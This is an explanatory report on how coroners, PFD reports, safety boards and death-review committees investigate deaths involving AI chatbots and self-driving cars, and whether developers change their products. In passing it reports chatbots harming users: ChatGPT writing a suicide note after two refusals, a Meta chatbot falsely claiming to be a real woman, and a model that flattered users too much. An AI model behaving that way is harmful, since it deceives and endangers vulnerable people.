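# Learning from deaths involving AI systems: how investigations could change what developers do

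## How deaths are investigated and what an AI developer could learn from them

When someone dies violently, unnaturally or for no known reason, most countries require an official to find out what happened. A growing number of these deaths involve artificial intelligence (AI). Some people confided in a chatbot before dying by suicide, others died after following a chatbot's advice about medicines, and self-driving cars have killed people. Such deaths raise the questions of whether anybody finds out that an AI system played a part, and whether the developer, the company that builds and runs the system, then changes it.

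What an AI developer can learn from a death depends a lot on who investigates it. Most investigators are trying to establish a fact, catch an offender or settle a claim, and making products safer is at most a secondary aim.

### Who investigates, and who may ask for changes

In England and Wales the main investigator is the coroner, a judge who investigates deaths that were violent or unnatural, have no known cause, or happened in custody. According to the Ministry of Justice's *A Guide to Coroner Services for Bereaved People* (2020), anyone with concerns may report a death to a coroner, who must then establish who died and how, when and where. The court hearing for this is called an inquest. A coroner may criticise what people did but may not blame anyone for the death; blame is a matter for the criminal and civil courts.

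A coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must also write a Prevention of Future Deaths report (PFD report) to a body that could reduce that risk, and the body must reply within 56 days. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*, the coroner describes the concern but may not recommend a particular remedy, and has no control over the quality of the reply.

American coroners descend from the same medieval English office but have a narrower task. In many states, physicians called medical examiners have replaced them. Both certify the cause of death (an injury or disease) and the manner (natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined). Each state sets its own rules on which deaths need investigating and what training the investigators need. The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) counted 22 states with medical examiners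 throughout and 11 with coroners in every county. Some of the officials who make the final decision have no medical training. The office's job is usually done once it has certified a suicide, regardless of what the person had written to a chatbot beforehand.

Police investigate whether someone committed a crime, and civil courts decide whether a company owes a family compensation. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over internal documents, but a settlement may end it before a judge or jury has made any findings. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, settled several families' suits in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

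Safety boards investigate accidents to prevent future ones. The best known is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators work out a probable cause, usually aiming to finish within 12 to 24 months, and the board can then send recommendations to manufacturers as well as regulators. Its staff follow up with the recipients to track what they do. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead. The NTSB covers aircraft, trains, roads, ships and pipelines, so a death after a chatbot conversation is outside its remit.

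Death-review committees review many deaths of one kind to find what they have in common. According to the National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention, every US state has a programme for reviewing children's deaths, whose members bring their agencies' records, discuss each case, enter the data and make recommendations. These reviews can help identify deaths involving a particular product. The Center's *Fatality Review Team News* (2026) announced a study, drawn from the reviews, of 153 sudden infant deaths in inclined sleepers, a type of sloping baby bed. A local coroner might have seen only one or two of these deaths. Some states have similar teams for suicides, and Wisconsin, according to ASTHO, the association of state health officials, is considering writing them into law.

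Hospitals have their own tradition of reviewing deaths without assigning blame, and *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes extending it to failures of clinical AI. Each review would end with a corrective action, a named person responsible for it, a timeline and a follow-up plan. That is more than a coroner can demand, but the proposal covers only events inside health care institutions.

So when an American dies after talking to a chatbot, a review committee is the only one of these bodies likely to recommend a change to the product, if one takes up the case.

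### Seven steps from a death to a safer product

For a death to make a product safer, seven things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices that an AI system was involved.
2. The records survive and an investigator obtains them. The most important is the chat log, the stored messages and replies with their times and, where the developer kept them, the model version and any safety flags.
3. An investigator judges what the system contributed. It may have been a but-for cause, without which the person would not have died, or a contributory cause, which played a more than minimal part whether or not the person would have died anyway.
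4. Somebody recommends a change.
5. The developer replies.
6. Somebody outside the company checks that the developer made the change and that it works.
7. Other developers learn of it and look for the same fault in their own products.

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, got some way along this path without any official involvement. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known how ill she was. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), they learned only months later that she had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a therapist. The friend had asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. If nobody had been able to open the laptop, they would probably never have found out.

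The later steps happened informally and incompletely. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in other people and "might be alive today", which is a but-for claim. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought that ChatGPT had answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that a trained human should be able to join such conversations. OpenAI replied by email to a reporter and pointed to Trusted Contact, an optional feature it had added in May 2026 that can alert a person the user has chosen. It did not link the feature to this death, and it reported "good adoption" without saying how many people use it. An outsider therefore cannot carry out the sixth step. Nobody had a duty to do any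 of this, and it happened largely because Reiley is a journalist.

The sixth step is a weak point for AI incidents in general. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses reported in news articles about 9,705 entries from three public incident databases, using one article per entry. They caution that a reported response may be only an announced commitment, and that they did not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked.

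### The kinds of death

The publicly known deaths fall into four main groups. Suicides after long conversations with a chatbot have drawn the most attention. One was the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and Fortune (2025) reported that his parents sued OpenAI that August. The second group is violence against others, such as the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned months earlier. The third is deaths after drug or medical advice, including that of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle who had an epileptic seizure after reducing her medication on a plan from ChatGPT. Her parents have sued. The fourth is deaths involving automated vehicles, such as that of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

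The groups differ most at the first step, noticing that an AI system was involved. After a crash, the car is at the scene. After a killing, detectives have good reason to search the suspect's devices. But after an overdose or a suicide, the toxicology report or the scene explains the death well enough for a death certificate, and may not point to a chatbot.

Some cases are hard to categorize. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey died after a fall in March 2025 while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which bases simulated conversations on reported cases, puts the case of a Florida man, whom police shot dead during a delusional crisis, under "homicide." Another compiler might reasonably have categorized his death differently, which would change the totals for each group.

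### Why the lists are not a count

No authority keeps a register of AI-related deaths. Existing lists come from press reports, lawsuits and databases built mostly from press reports.

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News in English and French and collected 71 articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm. Suicide deaths made up 57% of the 61 reports they could grade for severity, but because there were only 36 cases, that percentage counts a death more than once if several outlets covered it. The evidence behind the stories was thin by an investigator's standards, with 34 of 61 relying mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents.

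The number of entries in an AI incident database can differ greatly from the number of cases of harm. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports on AI failures, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 entries, which their software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all of them from two entries about chatbot use in general.

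The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026) is such a general entry, tagged "death" but not about a particular person. Entries about one person also need to be read with care. In the OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*, a machine-written summary states that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death". That judgment belongs to the third step, but here software made it from news coverage.

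Counts of these deaths include duplicates and miss deaths that never became public. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, so a list of lawsuits would omit her. She appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190* because her mother wrote an essay for the *New York Times*. Other deaths become public through the courts. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers one over which a mother sued OpenAI in June 2026. If a family neither writes about a death nor sues, or never opens the person's laptop, people compiling these counts have nothing to find.

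Even a complete list of deaths would not show how dangerous the products are. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which NPR calculated would be over 1.35 million people if the service has 900 million users. Among so many people at risk, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Without that expected number, called the background rate, nobody can tell from a list of deaths whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk.

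Growth in use also makes it harder to tell whether chatbots are becoming safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those figures, total harm grew even though the average conversation became safer. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's numbers to every other company's chatbot, but it still shows why a rising number of news stories is weak evidence either way.

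### What a developer can change, and what evidence it would need

A developer can retrain a model, make it refuse more requests, alter its crisis messages, check users' ages, have people review worrying conversations, or withdraw the model. Each of these changes calls for different evidence, and a finding that someone "used ChatGPT" before dying does not justify any of them.

To retrain a model after a death, a developer needs the whole conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that a minority of users drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. An investigator who sees only the last exchange may therefore miss the fault. It is just as important to know the model version. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations about self-harm that ChatGPT's default model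 gave acceptable replies about 40% of the time until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October. An inquest held in 2026 into a death in early 2025 could accurately describe a fault that OpenAI had already reduced, or one that had survived every update. The coroner cannot tell which without knowing the version and the results of a fresh test.

For refusals, the useful evidence is limited to the exact request, how the user framed it, and how many attempts the user made before the model complied. ChatGPT twice refused to write Rottenberg's suicide note and complied the third time. A developer can reproduce that sequence and test a fix.

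The effect of crisis messages is harder to judge, because the log shows only that a message appeared. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the number of the 988 crisis line, but NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted it. To find out whether such messages work, an investigator would need phone records or the crisis line's records, preferably from many cases.

A death can support an argument for stronger age checks only if the user was a minor, which Rottenberg was not. Investigators would also need to know the age the user gave, the age the developer's software estimated, and the restrictions that applied to the account.

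When human review is involved, the company holds most of the evidence. Investigators have to establish which messages the software flagged, who read them and when, and what the reviewers decided, none of which a family can learn from the dead person's laptop.

Withdrawing a model takes the most evidence. One death can expose a fault, but showing that a whole version is more dangerous than its predecessor requires comparing the two across many users, allowing for the background rate of deaths, and the developer holds the usage data. Developers can act quickly when they want to. According to an article on the website of Edelson, the law firm representing Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI reversed an upgrade to ChatGPT in spring 2025, a week after releasing it and less than three weeks after Raine died. His parents did not sue until August, so their lawsuit did not prompt the reversal. OpenAI said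 it reversed the upgrade because the new version flattered users too much, which many users had already complained about publicly.

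## Coroners' reports and the duty to reply in England and Wales and in Victoria

In England and Wales, the prevention of future deaths (PFD) report is the main official way for coroners to raise concerns from an inquest with the company behind a product. They can send one to an AI developer just as they can to a hospital. The threshold for issuing a report is low, but nobody is responsible for judging whether the reply is adequate.

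### When a coroner must write a report

The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it a duty for coroners to write PFD reports, which had previously been optional. The Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroners of England and Wales, explains the duty in *Chapter 16* of a handbook for coroners, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. A coroner must write a report if something in the investigation raises a concern that circumstances creating a risk of other deaths will occur or continue, and if the coroner believes that somebody should act to remove or reduce that risk.

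The handbook describes the first part as a relatively low threshold. The concern can come from anything in the investigation, including documents that nobody read out in court, and it need not relate to why the person died. After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, for example, the coroner raised a concern about survivors' need for mental health care.

A coroner can write a PFD report without deciding whether the death would have happened without the chatbot, or even whether the chatbot contributed to it. For deaths involving AI, this may be the procedure's most useful feature. If the coroner finds a reply in the chat log that could endanger another user, that is enough for a concern, and the developer cannot answer it by arguing that the person who died would have died anyway.

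The second part leaves more to the individual coroner's judgment. The High Court held in 2022 that two coroners could reach opposite opinions on the same facts without either being wrong, as long as both were rational. A coroner may also consider whether the recipient is realistically likely to act. The absence of a PFD report after an inquest therefore does not mean that the coroner found the product safe.

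Coroners also do not have to look for dangers. The report is a by-product of the inquest, and the handbook discourages coroners from prolonging a hearing to gather evidence for a report. A coroner who takes a narrow view of the inquest may therefore never come across the concern. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* (Kirton-Darling, 2023) describes the case of Jodey Whiting, a 42-year-old woman with physical and mental health problems who died by suicide in February 2017, about two weeks after the government had wrongly stopped her benefits. By her mother's account, the inquest lasted 37 minutes. The coroner said that questioning the benefits department's decisions was outside the court's remit, and the Court of Appeal did not order a new inquest until 2023. A coroner who thought a chatbot's role was also outside the court's remit would have no reason to ask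 for the chat log.

Delay can also remove the duty to report. The average inquest took an estimated 31.3 weeks in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025*. By the time an inquest ends, the likely recipient of a report may already have changed whatever worried the coroner, and if the change seems adequate, the duty no longer applies. Coroners may ask the recipient about its changes before they decide. An AI developer will nearly always have changes to describe, because it will probably have released a new model by then. The handbook discourages coroners from calling extra evidence on such points, so they may have to take the developer's word that the new model behaves better.

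Coroners have two ways around this. If a danger is urgent and easy to separate from the rest of the case, the coroner can report before the inquest ends, after considering the relevant evidence available so far. If one organisation has fixed its own fault but others may share it, the coroner can write to a regulator or government department instead. In an AI case, the second kind of report could prompt other developers to check their own products, which a reply from a single company would not do.

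### What a report may ask for, and what counts as a reply

A PFD report should be short and neutral in tone, and the Chief Coroner expects coroners to send it within ten working days of the inquest. Coroners may not recommend remedies. A coroner could write, for instance, that a chatbot kept answering questions after a user had disclosed a plan to die, but could not tell the developer to make it end such conversations. The coroner may propose that an organisation review a particular procedure, without suggesting what the review should conclude. The press often calls the concerns in a report "recommendations", which leads the public to think coroners have more power than they do.

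A recipient must reply within 56 days unless the coroner allows longer. It can meet this duty either by describing what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or by explaining why it proposes to do nothing.

After that the coroner has almost no role. There is no fine or other penalty for failing to reply, and the handbook warns coroners that they would exceed their powers by chasing a missing reply or asking for more detail about a vague one. They may write to the bereaved family, in neutral terms, to explain that the recipient has broken the law and that the court can do nothing about it. They can send the same letter to the recipient, which might prompt it to reply. They can also forward a poor reply to anyone who may find it useful, such as a regulator.

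Coroners cannot withdraw a report, even one that turns out to be based on a misunderstanding. A recipient that thinks the coroner has made a mistake can only say so in its reply.

The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the replies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* summarises the 2026 policy, under which coroners send everything in one package once the deadline has passed. Anyone can search the full text of reports published since January 2023, so other developers could look for concerns about products like theirs.

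The published record may be incomplete. The Chief Coroner usually removes details that could help someone cause a death, and the handbook's examples include websites that a person used to plan one. This could be read to cover a chatbot, though the name of the company that received the report would normally remain. The Chief Coroner may also decline to publish a reply that challenges a coroner's decision, so if a developer used its reply to dispute the outcome of an inquest, there might be no public sign that it had answered.

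### How often recipients reply

The best-known count comes from the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London founded by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards. The Times (2025) reported the Tracker's finding that, of about 5,000 PFD reports over 12 years, 1,495 (28%) had received no response and another 741 (14%) had received only partial responses.

Two studies co-written by Richards looked at particular medicines and found lower response rates. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, Anis, Heneghan and colleagues (2021) screened all 3,037 reports on the judiciary's website from July 2013 to the end of 2019. Of these, 113 were about people with heart or circulatory disease in whose deaths a blood-thinning drug, or the lack of one, had played a part. Coroners sent these 113 reports to 181 recipients, counting an organisation once for each report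 it received. 29% of recipients replied on time and 11% replied late, while the website had no reply from the other 60%.

Dernie, France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, used the same method on 3,897 reports and found 219 about deaths that involved opioids. Coroners had sent those 219 reports to 360 recipients, and the website had no reply from 53% of the recipients.

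These rates look much worse than the Tracker's 28% partly because the studies counted recipients and the Tracker counted reports. If a coroner writes to three organisations and one replies, the studies record two missing replies, but a count of reports with no response at all would omit the case.

Anis and colleagues also found that NHS bodies had answered 51% of the reports sent to them, government bodies 29% and professional bodies 19%. Private companies had answered one of the four reports sent to them, but four is too few to support any conclusion about how companies behave. Nearly everything researchers know about replies comes from health care, where most recipients are public bodies that deal with coroners regularly. An AI company might be more responsive because it has a brand to protect, or less responsive because its managers are abroad and unfamiliar with PFD reports.

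Even if every recipient replied, the reports would be a poor guide to how many people a product harms. Dernie and colleagues found that in a typical year coroners in England and Wales wrote PFD reports about only 1.2% of opioid-related deaths, so a developer that has received one report cannot assume there was only one such death.

### Why the official list of non-responders is so short

In late 2024, the Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, announced that she would publish the names of organisations that had failed to reply, to try to embarrass them publicly. She called the list a "badge of dishonour" (Prager and Smith, 2025, *Prevention of Future Death Reports*).

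The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists only 49 reports, compared with the Tracker's 1,495. Its four tables contain 25 reports for 2024, 12 and 9 for the following two half-years, and 3 for replies due between mid-December 2025 and mid-June 2026.

Much of the difference arises because the Tracker goes back to 2013, while the list starts with replies due in 2024. Nobody has published an official check of which replies were really missing in the decade before that.

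The researchers and Durran's office also define a missing reply differently. The researchers count a reply as missing if they cannot find it on the judiciary's website. Durran's office asks the coroners' offices, and lists a report only after they confirm that no reply has arrived. It leaves out recipients whose extensions have not expired, and is supposed to remove a name once the reply arrives. A reply that reached the coroner but was never put on the website would therefore be missing only by the researchers' definition.

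So the number of organisations that ignored a coroner is higher than the list shows and probably lower than the Tracker's figure. Nobody knows by how much, because finding out would require checking the older cases with each coroner's office.

Some people have nonetheless concluded from the list that little is wrong. In September 2025 the justice minister, Davies-Jones, told a parliamentary committee about Durran's first annual report in *Publication of the Chief Coroner's Annual Report for 2024* (2025). Coroners had issued 713 PFD reports in 2024, up from 569 the year before, and 16 of them still lacked at least one reply. Clyde & Co, a law firm that handles insurance and casualty claims, calculated from these figures in *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) that just over 2% of reports had gone unanswered. The firm concluded that the system was broadly effective and that major reform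 might not be justified.

The 2% covers only organisations that still had not replied many months after the deadline, and after Durran had named them publicly. It counts as successes those that replied only because they were on the list, and it does not reflect what any reply said. The count of 16 is also hard to reconcile with the 25 reports in the 2024 table, unless some entries remained listed after the replies had arrived.

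The list may still be making recipients more careful about the deadline. The newest table has 3 reports for half a year, compared with 9 and 12 for the two half-years before it, even though late replies should have shortened the older tables most. However, this is only one half-year, so the drop could be chance.

The list also suggests which organisations can ignore embarrassment. Ten of the 25 reports in the 2024 table had gone to the Ministry of Justice, its prison and probation service or one of its prisons, even though the ministry is responsible for policy on coroners. The same table includes one technology company, the American question-and-answer website Quora.

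### What the replies contain

The law requires a reply, but many replies contain little of use. Baker, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?*, analysed 210 replies to PFD reports about deaths related to mental health. Organisations tended to write generically instead of addressing the coroner's specific concerns. They cited existing policies that had not prevented the death, and tried to shift the blame to other organisations.

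An AI developer could easily do all of these things. It could write that it takes safety seriously, point to a usage policy that already forbids the conversation in question, and say that the user's doctors or family were better placed to help. Even if every statement were true, the coroner, the family and other developers could not tell from the reply whether the product had changed.

Baker and colleagues studied letters, however, which are an imperfect guide to what their senders do. A hospital may send a bland reply and fix the fault anyway, or describe a detailed plan and never carry it out. Somebody would have to check later whether the hospital had fixed the fault.

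The Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody (IAPDC, 2023) reviewed a sample of replies to coroners' reports. The law firm TLT's *Prevention without power* (2025) reports that very few of them gave specific dates for making changes, although the law requires a timetable for any action. Almost none referred to national evidence or to whether other places had the same problem.

The tone of these replies may partly reflect how organisations see the reports. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has tried to reassure them, describing a report in its *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* as "not a criticism or a badge of dishonour". (Durran had used "badge of dishonour" about failing to reply.) But a company being sued over the same death has good reason to avoid saying anything in a public letter that sounds like an admission.

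The most recent overview, *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), reviewed eight studies of PFD reports on suicide and other deaths related to mental health. The same problems came up across the studies, including poor communication between services, inadequate risk assessments and staff not following existing policies. Response rates were as low as 58% in some of the analyses. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the reports are good at identifying faults but that their effect on later deaths is unclear.

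The recurrence of similar concerns over the years is weak evidence that the reports have had limited effect, although Mitu and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A report may lead one hospital to fix a fault while other hospitals, which never saw the report, keep making the same mistake. Coroners would then keep reporting the same concern even if every recipient had acted on it. Anis and colleagues found that coroners sent most of their reports to local bodies and repeatedly raised similar concerns. This fits the explanation but does not rule out that recipients did nothing.

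### Two reports that preceded a change

Richards told The Times that very few PFD reports had led to meaningful change, and that other factors, such as new leadership, heavy media coverage or a determined family, had often triggered the change. Two cases show how hard it can be to separate these influences.

One concerns andexanet alfa, a drug that can stop severe bleeding in patients taking certain blood thinners. According to Anis and colleagues, a coroner raised a concern in a 2018 case, and NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, later appraised the drug and published guidance in May 2021. Hospitals began to introduce it. But the judiciary's website had no reply from the medicines regulator, so the researchers could not tell whether the coroner's report had made any difference.

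The path is easier to follow in the case of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died because of mould in his family's housing association home. His parents had pleaded for someone to deal with it, but nobody did anything except blame the family's lifestyle. As Kirton-Darling recounts, the coroner found in November 2022 that blaming the family was entirely unfair, the home was inadequately ventilated, and there should have been a more proactive response to the mould. The specialist magazine *Inside Housing* covered the inquest.

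The coroner also wrote to ministers, and the family campaigned for a change in the law. The government used a social housing bill already before Parliament to make the change. A provision in the Social Housing (Regulation) Act 2023, known as Awaab's Law, provided for deadlines by which social landlords must deal with dangerous hazards. The first of these deadlines took effect in October 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this the PFD report achieved. The public finding about the cause of death was probably more important, since it gave the family and the press something firm to cite. The request was also easy to turn into a rule, because an inspector can see mould and a landlord can meet a deadline for removing it. It is harder to write such a rule for a harmful pattern in weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

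### Victoria and New Zealand

Under the Coroners Act 2008, coroners in the Australian state of Victoria may recommend a specific step on any matter connected with a death they investigate, which coroners in England and Wales have no power to do. A public body that receives a recommendation must reply in writing within three months and state what, if anything, it has done or will do about it. The court then publishes the reply.

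In Victoria, as in England and Wales, the recipient must reply but need not agree. The difference is in how easily anyone can assess the reply. If a coroner has recommended a particular action by a particular date, a reader can compare the reply with the recommendation and later check whether the organisation acted. If the coroner has raised only a general concern, the recipient can choose its own remedy and then report that it has succeeded.

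The vaguer English approach also has an advantage for AI systems. A coroner is a lawyer, not an engineer, and might recommend a safeguard that does not work or that makes the chatbot less helpful to people in distress. Leaving the remedy to the developer avoids this, provided somebody competent checks the result.

The duty to reply is broader in England and Wales, where it applies to whoever receives the report, including a company. Victoria's duty applies only to public bodies, so a private AI developer could probably ignore a Victorian coroner's recommendation without breaking the law. To make its coroners' recommendations effective for chatbots, Victoria would need to extend the duty to private firms. England and Wales would need to let coroners be more specific in their reports, or have someone else supply the detail.

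Australia and New Zealand also do more to connect similar deaths. They share the National Coronial Information System, a central database of deaths reported to coroners. The system also provides free research to coroners who are drafting recommendations. TLT says the system's data contributed to safety measures for quad bikes, including compulsory helmets and subsidies for roll-over protection. TLT also mentions work on window-blind cords, which can strangle infants. Such a database could reveal a pattern in deaths involving chatbots only if coroners' files recorded the chatbot's involvement.

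New Zealand's coroners also publicise their findings in batches. *57 Deaths, One Warning* (Tukaki, 2026) describes how the Office of the Chief Coroner collected 57 findings from the first three months of 2026 in one report and drew attention to recurring risks.

The Chief Coroner of England and Wales has stopped sorting PFD reports into categories. The judiciary's reasons are that a coroner's job is to issue reports, not to analyse them for themes, and that the public can now search the full text. The old categories were not very reliable. Dernie and colleagues found that only 37% of the opioid reports appeared under the heading for deaths related to alcohol, drugs and medication. A search for "chatbot" may work better than a category would have, but it will miss any report that doesn't contain that word.

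Somebody must also have the time and a reason to search. According to the judiciary, using the lessons is a matter for government departments and other relevant bodies. Roberts (2026), in *Publication alone can't guarantee wider learning from student deaths*, discusses the government's position that PFD reports should drive wider learning and asks who makes that happen when a student dies. The same question applies to AI developers, because a company that did not receive a report has no duty to read it.

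### Whether anyone should enforce the reports

Reformers mostly want a new national body. INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families, campaigns for a "national oversight mechanism" to collect and follow up the recommendations of inquests and inquiries. Cowan (2023), arguing for an independent body in a legal magazine, noted that the panel on deaths in custody had also recommended one. TLT proposes giving such a body the power to compel replies and to judge whether the promised action deals with the risk. TLT also suggests that the government fund either the Tracker or a new research service, so that coroners can see what their colleagues have already reported.

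Durran disagrees with those who want coroners to monitor the results of their reports, because "coroners are judges, not regulators". A coroner's legal task is complete once the report has been issued, and she thinks it should end there.

This is an argument against coroners doing the work, but it does not settle whether somebody else should. In the same annual report, Durran attributed the public pressure on coroners to the lack of a system to oversee replies. She also acknowledged that some replies never come because nobody can enforce the duty to reply. A national body that oversaw replies would relieve coroners of a demand they cannot meet and let them remain judges.

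There is a good reason not to give coroners enforcement powers. They can issue a report after meeting only a low threshold, without first hearing from the recipient, and cannot withdraw it if they were wrong. Those rules are tolerable because the only legal consequence for the recipient is having to reply in writing. If a coroner's concern could lead to a fine or an order to change a product, companies would reasonably want a hearing, their own experts and a right of appeal. Inquests would take longer, and coroners might raise fewer concerns.

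A new body would face some of the same difficulty, depending on its powers. It would not need to judge safety to fine an organisation for missing the deadline. It would need inspectors to check whether a recipient had done what it promised, but they would be applying a standard the recipient had set for itself. Ordering a change that the recipient had refused to make would be full regulation, and Durran's distinction between judges and regulators applies most strongly to that power.

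Clyde & Co doubts that reform is likely, partly because the coroner service is already short of money and staff. But the firm also recognises the weakness of relying on reputation, since organisations that don't care about their reputation or their regulators can keep ignoring coroners without penalty. The list of non-responders puts pressure on organisations that do care, which were more likely to reply anyway.

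Checking whether developers keep their promises would probably be the most useful of the possible powers in an AI case. Suppose a developer replied that its next model would handle conversations about suicide more safely. Under the present rules, the process would end with that reply. An oversight body could ask for the test results when the model came out, compare them with those for the version the dead person had used, and publish both. It would need staff who understood such tests, and the developer would need to have kept the old version.

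## Committees that review many deaths of one kind

Coroners usually examine one death at a time, so they can easily miss a pattern that a death-review committee would notice. The strongest evidence that such committees save lives comes from British mental health care. Suicide rates fell in services that adopted one review body's recommendations, though it is less clear that the recommendations caused the decline.

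### How a committee works

Committees have standing members, typically doctors, police officers, social workers and public health staff, who may remember a similar death from last year when they discuss a new one. They define in advance which deaths they will review. England's Child Death Overview Panels, for instance, review the death of every child who normally lived in their area. This avoids the gaps in lists compiled from news reports and lawsuits.

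To review every case, a committee needs the records of people who never agreed to share them. In England, section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 provides a legal basis for using identifiable patient information without consent. In return, members must keep what they learn confidential.

The Department of Health and Social Care publishes standard forms for reviewing children's deaths. According to its *Child death reviews*, the review panel's office should be told of a death immediately and should notify the National Child Mortality Database within 24 hours. The agencies that dealt with the child then fill in a reporting form, with a supplementary form for particular causes such as drowning or suicide. The professionals who knew the child meet and draft an analysis. The panel reviews anonymised copies of all the forms, and its conclusions go into the national database.

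The common form lets panels combine their cases. If the form has no question about a particular detail, someone may mention it in the free-text account of the death, but others will leave it out, and nobody can tell whether that was because it was untrue or because they never thought of it.

### The National Confidential Inquiry

The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, a research team at the University of Manchester, reviews suicides by people who had been in contact with mental health services in the 12 months before they died. It works mainly from questionnaires instead of meetings, but otherwise follows the same principles as the committees.

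*Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide* (Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Inquiry gathers its cases. It starts with national statistics on deaths for which a coroner gave a conclusion of suicide or undetermined intent. Each mental health provider then checks which of these people had been its patients, and the Inquiry sends a detailed questionnaire to the clinician responsible for each patient's care. According to *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026), the database now covers more than 178,700 suicides, including over 45,500 by patients.

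In 2001 the Inquiry published a list of twelve recommendations for mental health services. While, Bickley and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of mental health service recommendations in England and Wales*, a study published in *The Lancet*, looked at whether services had adopted nine of them and what happened to suicide rates afterwards. The nine were:

- removing fixtures on wards that patients could use to harm themselves
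- a community crisis team available 24 hours a day
- an outreach team for people with severe mental illness who avoid ordinary services
- a written policy on following up patients within seven days of leaving hospital
- a written policy on patients who do not follow their treatment
- a written policy on patients with a "dual diagnosis", meaning a mental illness together with a drug or alcohol problem
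- a written policy on sharing information about risk with criminal justice agencies
- a written policy on reviewing each suicide with staff from several professions and sharing information with the family
- training in suicide risk for front-line staff at least every three years

All of these are easy to check. A service either has a 24-hour crisis team or does not, and can say when it started.

In 2002, 2004 and 2006, While and colleagues surveyed all 91 NHS mental health services in England and Wales. The average service had adopted 0.3 of the nine recommendations in 1998 and 7.2 in 2006. The researchers combined these answers with the Inquiry's records of 12,881 patients who died by suicide between 1997 and 2006.

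The researchers first compared services with each other. In 2006, services that had adopted at least seven recommendations had 9.13 suicides per 10,000 patients, compared with 11.03 in services that had adopted fewer. The difference was statistically significant in 2004, 2005 and 2006, but not in 2003.

They then compared each service's suicide rate before and after it adopted a recommendation. The rate fell after adoption for seven of the nine recommendations, and three of the falls were statistically significant. After services set up a 24-hour crisis team, the rate fell from 11.44 to 9.32 per 10,000 patients a year, or by nearly a fifth. It fell from 11.59 to 10.48 after they adopted a policy of reviewing suicides, and from 10.55 to 9.61 after they adopted a dual diagnosis policy.

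### What the before-and-after comparison cannot show

A comparison of this kind can show that fewer people died after a change, but not that the change was the reason, because suicide might have been falling everywhere. To check, While and colleagues looked at services that had not adopted each recommendation, and found no significant fall in suicide in any of those groups. This result is useful but not conclusive. By 2006 the average service had adopted 80% of the recommendations, so few non-adopters were left, and a real fall in a small group can easily miss statistical significance. The researchers also tested adopters and non-adopters separately, and did not report a test of whether one group had improved more than the other.

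Services also tended to adopt several recommendations at about the same time. The median year of adoption was 2002 or 2003 for each of the nine, so a fall in deaths after a crisis team opened could have come from one of the other changes. Better management or more staff could also have caused the fall, since either would make a service both safer and quicker to adopt new policies.

The timing of a policy can also mislead. A service might start reviewing suicides after an unusually bad year, and the following years would probably look better even if the reviews had no effect.

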